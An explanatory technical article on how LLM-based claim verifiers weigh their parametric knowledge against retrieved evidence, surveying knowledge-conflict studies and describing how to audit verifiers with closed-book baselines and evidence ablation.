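# When a language model's own knowledge overrides the evidence in claim checking

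## How a language model checks a claim against retrieved text

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a statement is true or whether a given source supports it. People apply it to political claims, scientific papers and, increasingly, text written by language models. Most systems have two stages. A search component finds passages relevant to the statement, and a second component reads them and returns a verdict. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to FEVER, a 2018 competition in checking statements against Wikipedia.

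In current systems, the second component is usually a large language model. The model learned a great deal in training, so it can often answer without the passages, and its answer looks the same whether or not it used them.

### From a text to a verdict

A claim is a single statement that is either true or false, and each claim is checked separately. An article or a chatbot's answer contains many claims, so the first step is to split it into individual claims, usually with a language model. For example, the sentence "Queen, a British rock band that formed in London, released *A Night at the Opera* in 1975" contains three claims: that Queen is a British rock band, that Queen formed in London, and that Queen released the album in 1975.

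A good claim states one indivisible fact and makes sense without the text around it, two of the properties listed in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024). Claims often keep pronouns from the original text, and *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) points out that these hurt the search for evidence. For example, a search for "They formed in London" could return a page about any band. It is less clear how finely to split claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting each claim into two to four smaller facts left GPT-4's performance almost unchanged and multiplied the cost by two to four. But the checker in that experiment already had the right document, so the experiment could not show whether splitting helps the search.

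The system next retrieves passages to check the claim against. Lexical search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim (BM25 is the standard formula), while semantic search turns the claim and passages into vectors and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the claim's. Many systems combine the two. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) gave the semantic score a weight of 0.9 and BM25 a weight of 0.1, and kept the five best sentences for each claim. For 94% of the 166 scientific claims they used for tuning, those five included at least one sentence that annotators had marked as evidence. They were searching within a single document that they knew to be the right one, which is much easier than searching the web.

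The last step belongs to the verifier, the language model that reads a claim and its evidence (the passages supplied with it) and returns a verdict. The prompt that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues used is typical. It tells the model to rely only on the supplied evidence and on no outside knowledge, to watch numbers, units and qualifiers such as "approximately", and to return one of three labels. *LLMpedia* (2026) draws the lines between such labels with unusual care:

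- *Supported*: the evidence states the claim, or the claim follows directly from it.
- *Refuted*: the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim.
- *Not enough information* (NEI): the evidence leaves the claim open, because it covers only part of the claim or nothing of it.

Under these definitions, a passage does not refute a claim just by leaving it out. For example, a biography that does not mention a prize does not refute the claim that its subject won one. Some systems add a fourth label for passages that conflict with one another.

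How a builder treats verdicts between Supported and Refuted can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 check medical answers in which clinicians had marked the errors. When only a Refuted verdict counted as catching an error, the system caught 25.6% of them. When "not enough information" (NEI) and "ambiguous" also counted, it caught 55.8%, but precision (the share of the errors it reported that were real) fell from 56.4% to 47.1%.

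### What the verifier knows already

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights, as opposed to what is in its prompt. The simplest way to observe it is to ask the model for a verdict on a claim without showing it any evidence, which is called a closed-book verdict. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, obtain it by changing the instruction from checking the claim strictly against the provided evidence to checking it from general knowledge. Because a model may answer differently from one run to the next, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, repeat the question and count the model as confident only if every run gives the same verdict.

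We can call the model's closed-book verdict its belief, as long as the word means only that verdict. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the model's parametric knowledge and the text in the prompt. Researchers have deliberately created such conflicts since at least 2021, for example by swapping the names in a passage.

Some designs depend on parametric knowledge, and using it is not a fault in itself. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system in which a model first grades an answer from memory and searches the web only when its uncertainty is above a threshold. Relying on memory becomes a problem when a system's verdict is presented as based on the evidence but is actually based on memory.

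### Missing evidence and mishandled evidence

A retrieval failure occurs when the passage needed to settle a claim never reaches the verifier. In a judgment failure, the verifier has the passage but still gives the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In its retrieval example, the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France" needs three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only one significant word with the claim, "France", so a search can easily miss it, and without it no verifier can reach the right verdict from the retrieved text.

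One real example of a judgment failure involves the FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence describing the holiday as honouring those contributions, and the verifier's written reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information" (NEI). The final answer was wrong even though the evidence was complete and the reasoning was correct, and parametric knowledge apparently played no part. An audit that blamed the model's memory for every bad verdict would misdiagnose this kind of error.

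How often each failure occurs depends heavily on how hard the search is. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same 293 claims twice through a pipeline built on a small model with 9 billion parameters. In one run, the search covered only passages that annotators had picked out, and the verifier had the complete evidence in 56 of the 62 errors on claims that had evidence. In the other, it covered the full collections, including a Wikipedia snapshot of some 20.8 million passages. Errors rose to 90, and the verifier had the complete evidence in only 20 of them. Even 20 may be an overcount, because for the real-world claims in that run, evidence counted as complete if something from every cited page was retrieved. Usmanova and colleagues similarly call retrieval the main bottleneck. In their tests, replacing retrieved passages with those the annotators had chosen raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points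 across models.

These results are compatible because better search removes the larger share of errors in an open collection, and most of the remaining errors are failures of judgment.

Some judgment failures are disagreements about the standard of proof. One FEVER 2.0 claim describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a horror film. The evidence calls it science fiction, which the annotators took as a refutation, but the verifier answered "not enough information" (NEI) because a film could be both. The verifier's answer is defensible under the strict definitions in *LLMpedia*. A builder has to decide which inferences the verifier may draw, and specify them in the prompt, before counting such answers as errors.

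### Four failures with one claim

Judgment failures that involve parametric knowledge take several forms, which can't be distinguished from the label alone. Suppose a verifier checks the true claim "Queen formed in London" (an example adapted from Deng and colleagues) against this retrieved passage: "Roger Taylor grew up in Cornwall and formed Queen in London in 1970 with Brian May and Freddie Mercury." If the verifier returns Refuted, it could have reached that label in at least three ways.

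*Ignoring* the evidence means giving a verdict that would be the same whatever the evidence contained. Suppose training left the model with the mistaken belief that Queen formed in Liverpool. Given the claim that Queen formed in London, it returns Refuted because of that belief alone, and would do so even if the passage were about something unrelated.

*Misreading* is taking the evidence to mean something it does not. Here the verifier links Cornwall to the band instead of the drummer, concludes that Queen formed in Cornwall, and rejects the claim. This mistake can happen without any prior belief about Queen, although a belief can make a wrong reading more likely.

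*Overruling* is when a verifier reads the evidence correctly but decides against it because of parametric knowledge. For example, a passage may support the claim that a band formed in London, but the verifier returns Refuted because its parametric knowledge places the formation in Liverpool. Unlike a verifier that ignores the evidence, this one takes the passage's content into account, so a more authoritative passage might have changed the verdict.

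A model is *misled* when an incorrect passage makes it give up a correct belief. For example, the model may correctly believe that Queen formed in London, but label that claim Refuted because the search returns a page that gives Liverpool instead.

All four routes lead to the same wrong label, but each needs a different fix. A verifier that misreads the text may do better with shorter passages or a stronger model. A verifier that overrules the text reads it correctly but gives it too little weight. Making a verifier follow its evidence more closely will reduce overruling but, other things being equal, will also make it easier to mislead.

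Huang and colleagues divide verifier errors in a partly similar way, using a list they built by having language models sort the reasoning of six verifiers. The list separates misunderstanding the claim or the evidence from using information that the evidence does not contain. It also includes poor selection among passages, weak inference, misplaced confidence, and a verdict that does not match the reasoning before it, as in the Labor Day case.

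### Verdicts on the text and verdicts on the facts

Whether the last of the four Queen verdicts was a mistake depends on what the system is for. A system gives a verdict on the text when it judges whether the supplied evidence supports the claim, regardless of the facts. It gives a verdict on the facts when it judges whether the claim is true, using the evidence as one source among others. When the page says the band formed in Liverpool, Refuted is the right verdict on the text but the wrong verdict on the facts.

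A verdict can also match the facts but not the retrieved text. If the search returns a page about Queen's costumes and the verifier answers Supported from memory, the claim is true, but the correct verdict is NEI because the page doesn't contain enough information to support it.

Someone checking a summary against a contract, or a sentence against its footnote, needs to know whether the source supports the claim, while someone checking a rumour needs to know whether the claim is true. The table shows which verdict each would want for the true claim "Queen formed in London", depending on whether the verifier's belief and its evidence are right.

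| Verifier's belief | Evidence | Wanted verdict on the text | Wanted verdict on the facts | Failures to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (London) | Right (London) | Supported | Supported | Ignoring, which leaves no trace in the label |
| Wrong (Liverpool) | Right (London) | Supported | Supported | Ignoring, misreading, overruling |
| Right (London) | Wrong (Liverpool) | Refuted | Supported | On the text: ignoring, overruling. On the facts: being misled |
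| Wrong (Liverpool) | Wrong (Liverpool) | Refuted | Supported, but neither source leads there | A confident wrong verdict on the facts |

The two kinds of verdict differ when the evidence is wrong. If the model's belief is right, a verdict on the facts requires some rule for weighing belief against evidence, since the verifier has no label showing which to trust. If both are wrong, the best outcome is that the verifier doubts the source and abstains. Sun and colleagues leave this case out of their tests because it cannot lead to a correct conclusion.

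Published tests do not always make clear whether they score verdicts on the text or on the facts, and the same behaviour can earn opposite marks. Deng and colleagues want a verifier to switch to NEI once its supporting evidence is gone, even if the claim is true and the model knows it, so they score verdicts on the text. Sun and colleagues score verdicts on the facts, giving verifiers passages that a language model has altered to be false and counting a verdict as correct when it matches the truth.

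Qwen3-32B, an open model, judged 87.72% of the claims correctly with no evidence and 44.70% after reading misleading passages. This drop is a serious failure if the model is meant to check whether claims are true. If it is meant to check whether a source supports a claim, its verdicts should follow the passages, and its accuracy should have dropped further. The model kept its original verdict on about half of the claims it had first judged correctly, so it does neither job well.

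### Why accuracy hides the problem

The usual measure of a verifier is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the annotators' labels. Sun and colleagues note that standard benchmarks pair each claim with clean, true evidence. When the model's own belief is also right, it reaches the same label whether it reads the evidence or relies on memory, so accuracy can't distinguish the two.

A verifier's accuracy can conceal how little it uses the evidence. Suppose a verifier uses the evidence on a share *r* of the claims, always correctly, and answers the rest from memory, where it is right with probability *k*. Its accuracy is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*k*. If *k* is 0.5, accuracy ranges from 50% for a verifier that never uses the evidence to 100% for one that always does. If *k* is 0.88, about Qwen3-32B's accuracy in the closed-book test, the range is only 88% to 100%, which makes the two harder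 to tell apart.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a verifier ignores some of the evidence or reads it all and makes mistakes. Suppose a verifier is right on 80% of the claims with no evidence and on 90% with the annotators' evidence. By the formula above, it would score 90% if it read the evidence for half of the claims and answered the others from memory. It would also score 90% if it read all the evidence and got one claim in ten wrong.

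A program can sometimes score well without reading the evidence or knowing the facts, just because one label is more common than the others. Two thirds of the 100 AVeriTeC claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used are false, so a program that always answers Refuted scores 66%, one point more than their full pipeline scored even with hand-picked evidence. In the benchmark of Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, always answering NEI scores 50.4%. This second strategy gets a macro-F1 of only 0.22 out of 1, because macro-F1 gives each label equal weight.

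A model can also predict a claim's label from its wording. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, Usmanova and colleagues got their best accuracy, 61.8%, from a model that had learned to predict labels from the claim alone. It beat the top two systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition, both of which search for evidence. A model can get a high macro-F1 score through this shortcut or by remembering the answers.

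The problem is smaller where models know less. On biomedical claims, *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.331 for a language model without evidence and 0.648 with the annotators' evidence. Memory alone therefore cannot account for nearly half of the second score. The closed-book score (without evidence) belongs next to every accuracy figure because the gap between them roughly measures what the evidence contributed. The gap is an average, so it does not identify the claims on which the verifier ignored its passages.

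Removing the evidence and asking again helps show whether a model relied on it. Deng and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model ordinary training on claims paired with their evidence, and it reached 96.18% accuracy on FEVER. When they deleted the sentences it had cited and asked again, it kept about 89% of that accuracy. Another copy, also trained to answer "not enough information" (NEI) when the evidence was missing, scored 95.66% before the deletion and lost 99% of that accuracy after it.

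Memory may not account for the whole difference. The ordinary copy was trained on no examples in which NEI was the right answer, so part of its persistence could come from having learned to output only Supported or Refuted. Sentences left in the document that still backed the claim probably explain little of the difference, since the two copies cited nearly the same share of the annotated evidence. The ordinary copy was half a point more accurate, so a builder comparing the two on accuracy would have chosen it.

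## Which facts and which prompts make a model hold to its own belief

To catch a verifier overruling its evidence, an auditor needs claims where the verifier has a belief, the evidence contradicts it, and the verifier is likely to keep it anyway. The last condition is the hardest to arrange. Current models usually accept what they have just read, so a random sample of claims may contain hardly any overruling.

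Most research on this uses questions instead of claims. Researchers ask a model a question with no passage, then ask again with a passage that gives a different answer. The model holds to its belief if it repeats its first answer and follows the passage if it switches. For example, a model that answers "London" when asked where Queen formed holds to its belief if it gives the same answer after reading a page that says Liverpool.

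In most of these experiments the passage is false, so a model that holds to its own belief is right about the facts but wrong about what the passage supports. The experiments don't distinguish cases where the model ignored the passage from cases where it considered the passage and rejected it.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, each with a passage containing the answer. They made the passages false by replacing every mention of the answer with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the same dataset. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. They trained T5, a language model, to answer questions with a passage provided, then took the questions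 it got right with the original passage and asked them again with the altered one.

T5 often gave the original answer even though the passage no longer contained it. The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, did so on up to 20% of the questions. The version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so on up to 75%. Both did so most often on questions that were in their training data or resembled ones that were. Larger models also did so more often, across sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

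Builders who reuse this design should know that its main measure, the memorization ratio, ignores answers that are neither the original nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues define the ratio as *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ), where *p*ₒ is how often the model gives the original answer and *p*ₛ is how often it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions in 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, its ratio is 20/70, or about 0.29. Answers of this third kind were common in this experiment, since the version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. In claim checking, the equivalent is a verifier that answers NEI when a passage plainly contradicts its belief.

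Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite. When models saw only a fluent, well-written passage supporting a different answer, they adopted that answer about 96% of the time. That figure comes from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which tries to reconcile the two findings. Its explanation is that after a name swap, the rest of the passage still fits the old name, and a model can notice that they don't match, whereas a fluent passage is consistent throughout.

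This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it by giving the same models both kinds of passage. The models also differed, since Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on question sets whose answers it could memorise, while Xie and colleagues prompted general-purpose models. Either the passages or the models could account for much of the gap.

Whether a model keeps its own belief also depends on how many of the passages contradict it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports on a model that reads many passages at once. When every passage contained the false answer, the model still gave the memorised one 2% to 15% of the time. When only some of them did, it leaned towards the original answer. A verifier that receives five passages, one of which contradicts its belief, is in the second situation.

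### How wrong the passage is and how sure the model is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error in the evidence. They had GPT-4o write more than 1,200 questions from passages on six subjects: drug dosages, news, sports records, years, names and places. They then changed the answer in each passage by a known amount, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They changed names to three degrees, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, the invented Bilgorn Grevalle or the absurd Blob Lawnface.

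Six models answered every question with and without its passage. When a model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-3.5 adopted the false answer 62.6% of the time and GPT-4o 60.8%. The other four ranged from 52.9% for Llama-3 down to 31.3% for Claude Opus. Only two models therefore exceeded 60%, although Wu and colleagues summarise the result as models overriding their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time. These figures are out of date, since newer models have replaced all six. The test also contained far more false passages than an ordinary search would return.

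When the passage was right and the model was wrong, the models kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time, much less often than they were misled. This is the worst case for a checker, because the verdict is then wrong about both the text and the facts. One likely reason it was rare is that models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers.

Models held to their own answers more often when they were more confident in them. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model assigned to the words of its closed-book answer, which they could obtain for three of the models. For each 10-percentage-point rise in this probability, the rate of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and the model. Models also adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the original. An auditor who wants to see a verifier misled should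 therefore use small errors, since it is more likely to hold to its own belief when the errors are gross.

Whether a model holds a correct belief for a passage to contradict depends on the subject. With no passage, GPT-4o answered 62.8% of the sports questions correctly but only 8.8% of the news questions, which came from articles published in March 2024. A test built on recent news would therefore contain few cases where a false passage contradicts a correct belief.

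Wu and colleagues also added four more documents, chosen by similarity to the question. GPT-4o then adopted the false answer 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%, presumably because the added documents did not repeat it. Claude Opus's rate fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%. But when the correct passage replaced the altered one, Claude Opus gave the right answer from it 77.8% of the time with the added documents and 90.1% without them.

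### When the model has already answered

Jeripity Venkata's May 2026 experiment tests how newer models respond to a document that contradicts their belief, depending on whether they see it before or after they have answered the question.

The experiment uses 450 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, split into three groups of 150 by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each false document is a single unhedged sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The wrong answer is drawn at random from answers of the same type. Each of five models answered first with no document, then with the false sentence placed before the question. A further run included the model's first answer as its own earlier reply, followed by a user message announcing that a new source disagreed, then the false sentence and the question again.

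The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer. The last two columns show the results for the least-viewed and most-viewed subjects in the run with an earlier answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
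| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

These sentences were cruder than Longpre and colleagues' passages, yet four of the five models accepted them almost every time when given nothing else. A random name alone is evidently not enough to make a recent model hold to its own belief.

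An earlier answer made every model except Gemini hold to its own belief noticeably more often. DeepSeek's drop in following the false sentence overstates how firmly it held, because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. Where the earlier answer appears also seems to matter. When the user's message reported it ("You said ..."), Claude Sonnet 4.6 still followed the false sentence 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that these two models treat such a report as information from the user, not as a commitment of their own.

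The comparison has a flaw that the paper does not discuss. Only the run that presents the model's answer as its own reply includes a warning that a new source disagrees. That warning could explain some of the model's greater tendency to keep its answer, because it signals a conflict. Running the two-step conversation with and without the warning would separate its effect from that of presenting the answer as the model's own reply.

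How well known a fact was mattered mainly after the model had answered. Given only the sentence, GPT-5.5 followed it on 99.3% of the obscure questions and 98.7% of the well-known ones. The exception was Llama, which followed it on 94.7% of the obscure questions but only 72.0% of the well-known ones. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts after it has answered, but the results give that rate for obscure ones.) Jeripity Venkata also counted how often editors had revised each subject's entry in the public database Wikidata, as a sign of how settled the fact was. These counts added nothing once the calculation included popularity.

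Many of the models' beliefs in this experiment were wrong. With no document, the models answered between 39.6% (DeepSeek) and 62.0% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly. Llama was more likely to keep its answer when that answer was right. When the user's message reported Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had first got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no reliable difference.

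Most of the paper's questions concern stable facts about creative works, such as a film's director or genre, and claims about office holders or prices may behave differently. The random answers also varied in plausibility. One named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, which any model has good reason to reject. When Jeripity Venkata dropped all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence alone, Llama's popularity effect after an earlier answer shrank by about half.

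### What the prompt asks for

Jeripity Venkata found that the instruction had the strongest influence on whether a model held to its own belief. In a separate run, the same five models answered 100 of the questions with the false sentence in view, under two instructions. When told to use only the document, they adopted the false answer almost every time. The other instruction told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then adopted the false answer in 6% of its replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8%, Gemini in 12%, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%, leaving out replies that gave neither answer. Gemini had followed the false sentence in nearly every earlier run, and it held to its own belief only when told to use its own knowledge.

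*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) examined the effect of the task in more detail. The researchers started with questions that have more than one acceptable answer, each backed by a real passage. They asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model accepted one answer and rejected the other every time. This left 177 questions for the smallest OLMo2 model and 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

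The model then saw a passage that agreed with its belief, a plausible contradiction or an implausible one. The plausible contradictions were the real passages behind the other answer. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones by editing real passages until they clashed with common sense. In one example from its instructions, the sources date the US Navy's first use of the Whitehead torpedo to the 1890s, and the edited passage gives 1752. Sun, Bai and Dredze set four types of task on this material:

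- *Knowledge-free*: copy out the sentence in the passage that answers the question.
- *Contextual*: answer from the passage alone.
- *Parametric*: ignore the passage and answer from belief.
- *Parametric-contextual*: combine the two, giving both answers if they differ.

The same conflict can affect Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, a lot in one task and little in another. Scores are out of 100, using accuracy for the contextual and parametric tasks and F1, which gives partial credit, for the other two.

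| Task | Passage agrees with belief | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-free | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Contextual | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Parametric | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Parametric-contextual | 89.9 | 62.7 | 61.1 |

Performance on the copying task did not drop. In the contextual task, the implausible passage lowered performance the most, because the model went back to its belief or picked another wrong option. In the parametric task, the plausible passage lowered it the most, because the model adopted the passage's answer against instructions. In the task that combines the two, naming only one of the two correct answers was enough for an F1 of 67. Qwen2.5-14B gave exactly the two expected answers on only 2.1% of the questions with a plausible contradiction, so it usually failed to report the conflict.

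GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. In the parametric task, it scored 89.2 when the passage agreed with its belief, 33.7 with a plausible contradiction and 71.8 with an implausible one. In the contextual task, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one. Sun, Bai and Dredze report a larger gap of 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B, although they call GPT-5.2's the largest.

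A verifier's prompt sets one of these tasks, whether or not its builder intended it. Judging a claim only against the supplied text is a contextual task. Judging whether it is factually true, using both the text and the model's own knowledge, is parametric-contextual, and judging it without any text is parametric. A prompt that supplies passages and asks only "Is this claim true?" doesn't specify whether the model should also use its own knowledge, so the model follows its default.

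The two papers disagree about how well instructions work. Jeripity Venkata found that models told to use only the document did so almost perfectly, while Sun, Bai and Dredze found large losses under a similar instruction. The materials probably explain much of this. A one-sentence document that states the answer needs no interpretation, but a model can misread a rewritten passage followed by four options, as well as overrule it. When told to use its own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 almost never took the false answer, but a plausible passage lowered GPT-5.2's score by more than 55 points. In the GPT-5.2 test, the contradictions came from real sources, on questions with more than one defensible answer, and models may hold weaker beliefs about such questions. A builder whose evidence consists of real web pages should expect results closer to those in *Task Matters*.

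Telling a model which source to rely on matters much more than how forcefully the prompt says it, and stronger wording does not reliably help. Sun, Bai and Dredze tested three strengths of wording on two small models, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Averaged over all tasks, Mistral-7B's score rose from 45.7 to 49.5, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8. The losses from conflict between the evidence and the model's own knowledge followed the same pattern at every strength.

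### Choosing claims and prompts for a test

Results from question answering do not carry over unchanged to claim checking. Against false passages, Qwen3-32B kept about half of its correct verdicts in the test by Sun, Shang and colleagues, but most of the models that Jeripity Venkata tested kept their own answers on fewer than 5% of the questions when they were given only the false sentence. The two tests used different models and passages, but they also differed in the form of the task. The claim "Queen formed in London" puts an answer in the prompt, which a question about where Queen formed does not. According to Sun, Bai and Dredze, Kortukov and colleagues (2024) found that models were more likely to keep a wrong belief if the believed answer appeared anywhere in the text they were given. If this applies to claims, a verifier should keep its belief most often when the claim states that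 belief and the evidence refutes it. A test set should include such claims, and also claims that the evidence supports but the verifier believes to be false.

Four features of the claim, the passage and the prompt help predict where a verifier will hold:

- *Popularity of the fact.* Choose claims about subjects with many Wikipedia page views, and check that the verifier gives the same closed-book verdict every time. After an earlier answer, popularity moved the rate of following a false sentence by 21 to 31 points in four of Jeripity Venkata's five models. With the sentence alone, it made little difference to any model but Llama, so popular claims by themselves may show nothing.
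- *Plausibility of the passage.* To test verdicts on the text, include passages that a reader would doubt, such as one dating Queen's formation to 1870. To test whether the verifier is easily misled, use 1971. Wu and colleagues found that larger errors were less persuasive, and GPT-5.2's results in *Task Matters* agree. The rule has exceptions. In the contextual task, Mistral-7B scored 28.5 with plausible contradictions and 38.2 with implausible ones, so it is worth including both kinds. Passages that explain themselves are harder to resist. When Sun, Bai and Dredze added an explanation to the plausible passages, Qwen2.5-14B's contextual score rose from 70.2 to 85.5 and its parametric score fell from 25.7 to 4.1.
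- *Prior commitment.* Compare a verifier that sees the evidence in a fresh conversation with one that has already given its closed-book verdict in the same conversation. Jeripity Venkata found 14 points less following in the second case for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, though the announcement of a disagreement may account for part of that. A pipeline that asks for a verdict from memory before searching creates this condition by design, and so can a model that checks its own output.
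- *Task wording.* Run the production prompt beside one that says to use only the evidence and one that invites the model's own knowledge. Changing the instruction moved Jeripity Venkata's models by 29 to 94 points, more than anything else in that experiment. If the production prompt gives results close to those of the prompt that invites the model's own knowledge, the verifier is probably not giving verdicts on the text. Looser wording also makes the other features matter more. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt asking for reasonable judgment made GPT-4 follow passages less than a strict one did, and that the difference was greatest where it was most confident.

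## Testing a verifier by removing its evidence

An auditor can measure how much a verifier depends on its evidence by taking the evidence away. The verifier first judges every claim closed-book, as a baseline. It then judges each claim with evidence, and again after the auditor deletes the sentences it cited. If it bases its verdicts on the text, its answer after the deletion should be "not enough information" (NEI).

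### The closed-book baseline

The closed-book prompt should let the model decline to answer, as *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) does by adding UNKNOWN to the labels TRUE and FALSE. The auditor then records coverage, which is the share of claims the model decides, and accuracy on those claims. A model that decides 40 of 100 claims and gets 34 right has 40% coverage and 85% accuracy. If the prompt forced it to decide the other 60 as well, and it guessed half of them correctly, it would score 64%, and the auditor could not tell from that score that it had guessed on 60 claims.

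Most published baselines force the model to choose a verdict. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models only the claim and asked whether it was supported or refuted, then gave the same models the annotated evidence. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the five models.

| Claims | Claim only | With annotated evidence |
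|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 53–64% | 61–65% |
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% |
| ClimateFEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% |

Llama-3.1-70B was already 83% accurate on ClimateFEVER without evidence, and adding the evidence raised its accuracy only to 84%. Evidence also added little on HOVER, but for a different reason. HOVER claims require the model to combine several facts, and the models did badly even when given the right sentences.

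The per-label figures for ClimateFEVER imply that about 72% of its claims share one label, so the weakest model's 72% accuracy is no better than giving that label every time. FEVEROUS has equal numbers of each label, but all five models leaned towards Refuted on it. Llama-3.1-70B correctly labelled 91% of the refuted claims but only 34% of the supported ones. A model that answers Refuted whenever a claim is unfamiliar will be right about many false claims without knowing anything about them. An auditor should therefore report closed-book accuracy for each label, and treat a correct Refuted answer as weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct Supported one.

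Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, tested nine sets of claims and measured ROC-AUC, the percent probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one (50 is chance). GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 without evidence. It scored 99.5 on simple sentences placing a city in a country, 76.7 on real-world claims from AVeriTeC, and 62.8 on X-Fact, a set of claims in 25 languages. Models declined to answer much more often in languages other than English, in up to 58% of cases, which an auditor has to count as undecided.

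They also gave Llama-3.1-8B the top five search snippets for each claim, which raised its average score from 74.7 to 77.7. The gain came from two of the nine sets, AVeriTeC (62.9 to 74.4) and X-Fact (51.9 to 73.3). On the other seven, the score stayed the same or fell by up to 2.8 points.

Specialised claims give a very different baseline, even for a newer model. *MOF-VERIFY* (2026) tests models on claims about metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystalline materials. On the first task, which depends on entries in a database of crystal structures, GPT-5.4 got a macro-F1 of 11.1 out of 100 with no evidence and 82.9 with the right evidence. On another task, which depends on a condition that an expert had specified, it scored 58.1 with no evidence and 64.5 with the right evidence, but search results lowered its score to 43.2. Because the baseline varies with the kind of claim, an auditor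 needs to measure it on the claims that the checker will receive.

### Claim-only classifiers

A verifier can also score well closed-book by predicting labels from the wording of the claims, as on ClimateCheck. Researchers found this problem in FEVER well before language models became the usual verifiers. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, on FEVER claims and their labels without any evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the most common label. The best system that read the evidence scored only about eight points higher than BERT did without it.

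The annotators wrote many of the false claims by altering true sentences, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 88% of the uses of "failed to" were in refuted claims. To see how much world knowledge helped, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice, starting once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. The first version scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%, so knowledge in the learned representations explained little of the result.

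A classifier that sees only the claim does better when a test leaves out Not Enough Info claims. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a claim-only classifier scored 61.5% on all three FEVER labels and 79.1% on Supported and Refuted alone. With evidence, the same kind of model scored 88.9% and 92.2%. The evidence therefore added 27 points in the first setting and 13 in the second.

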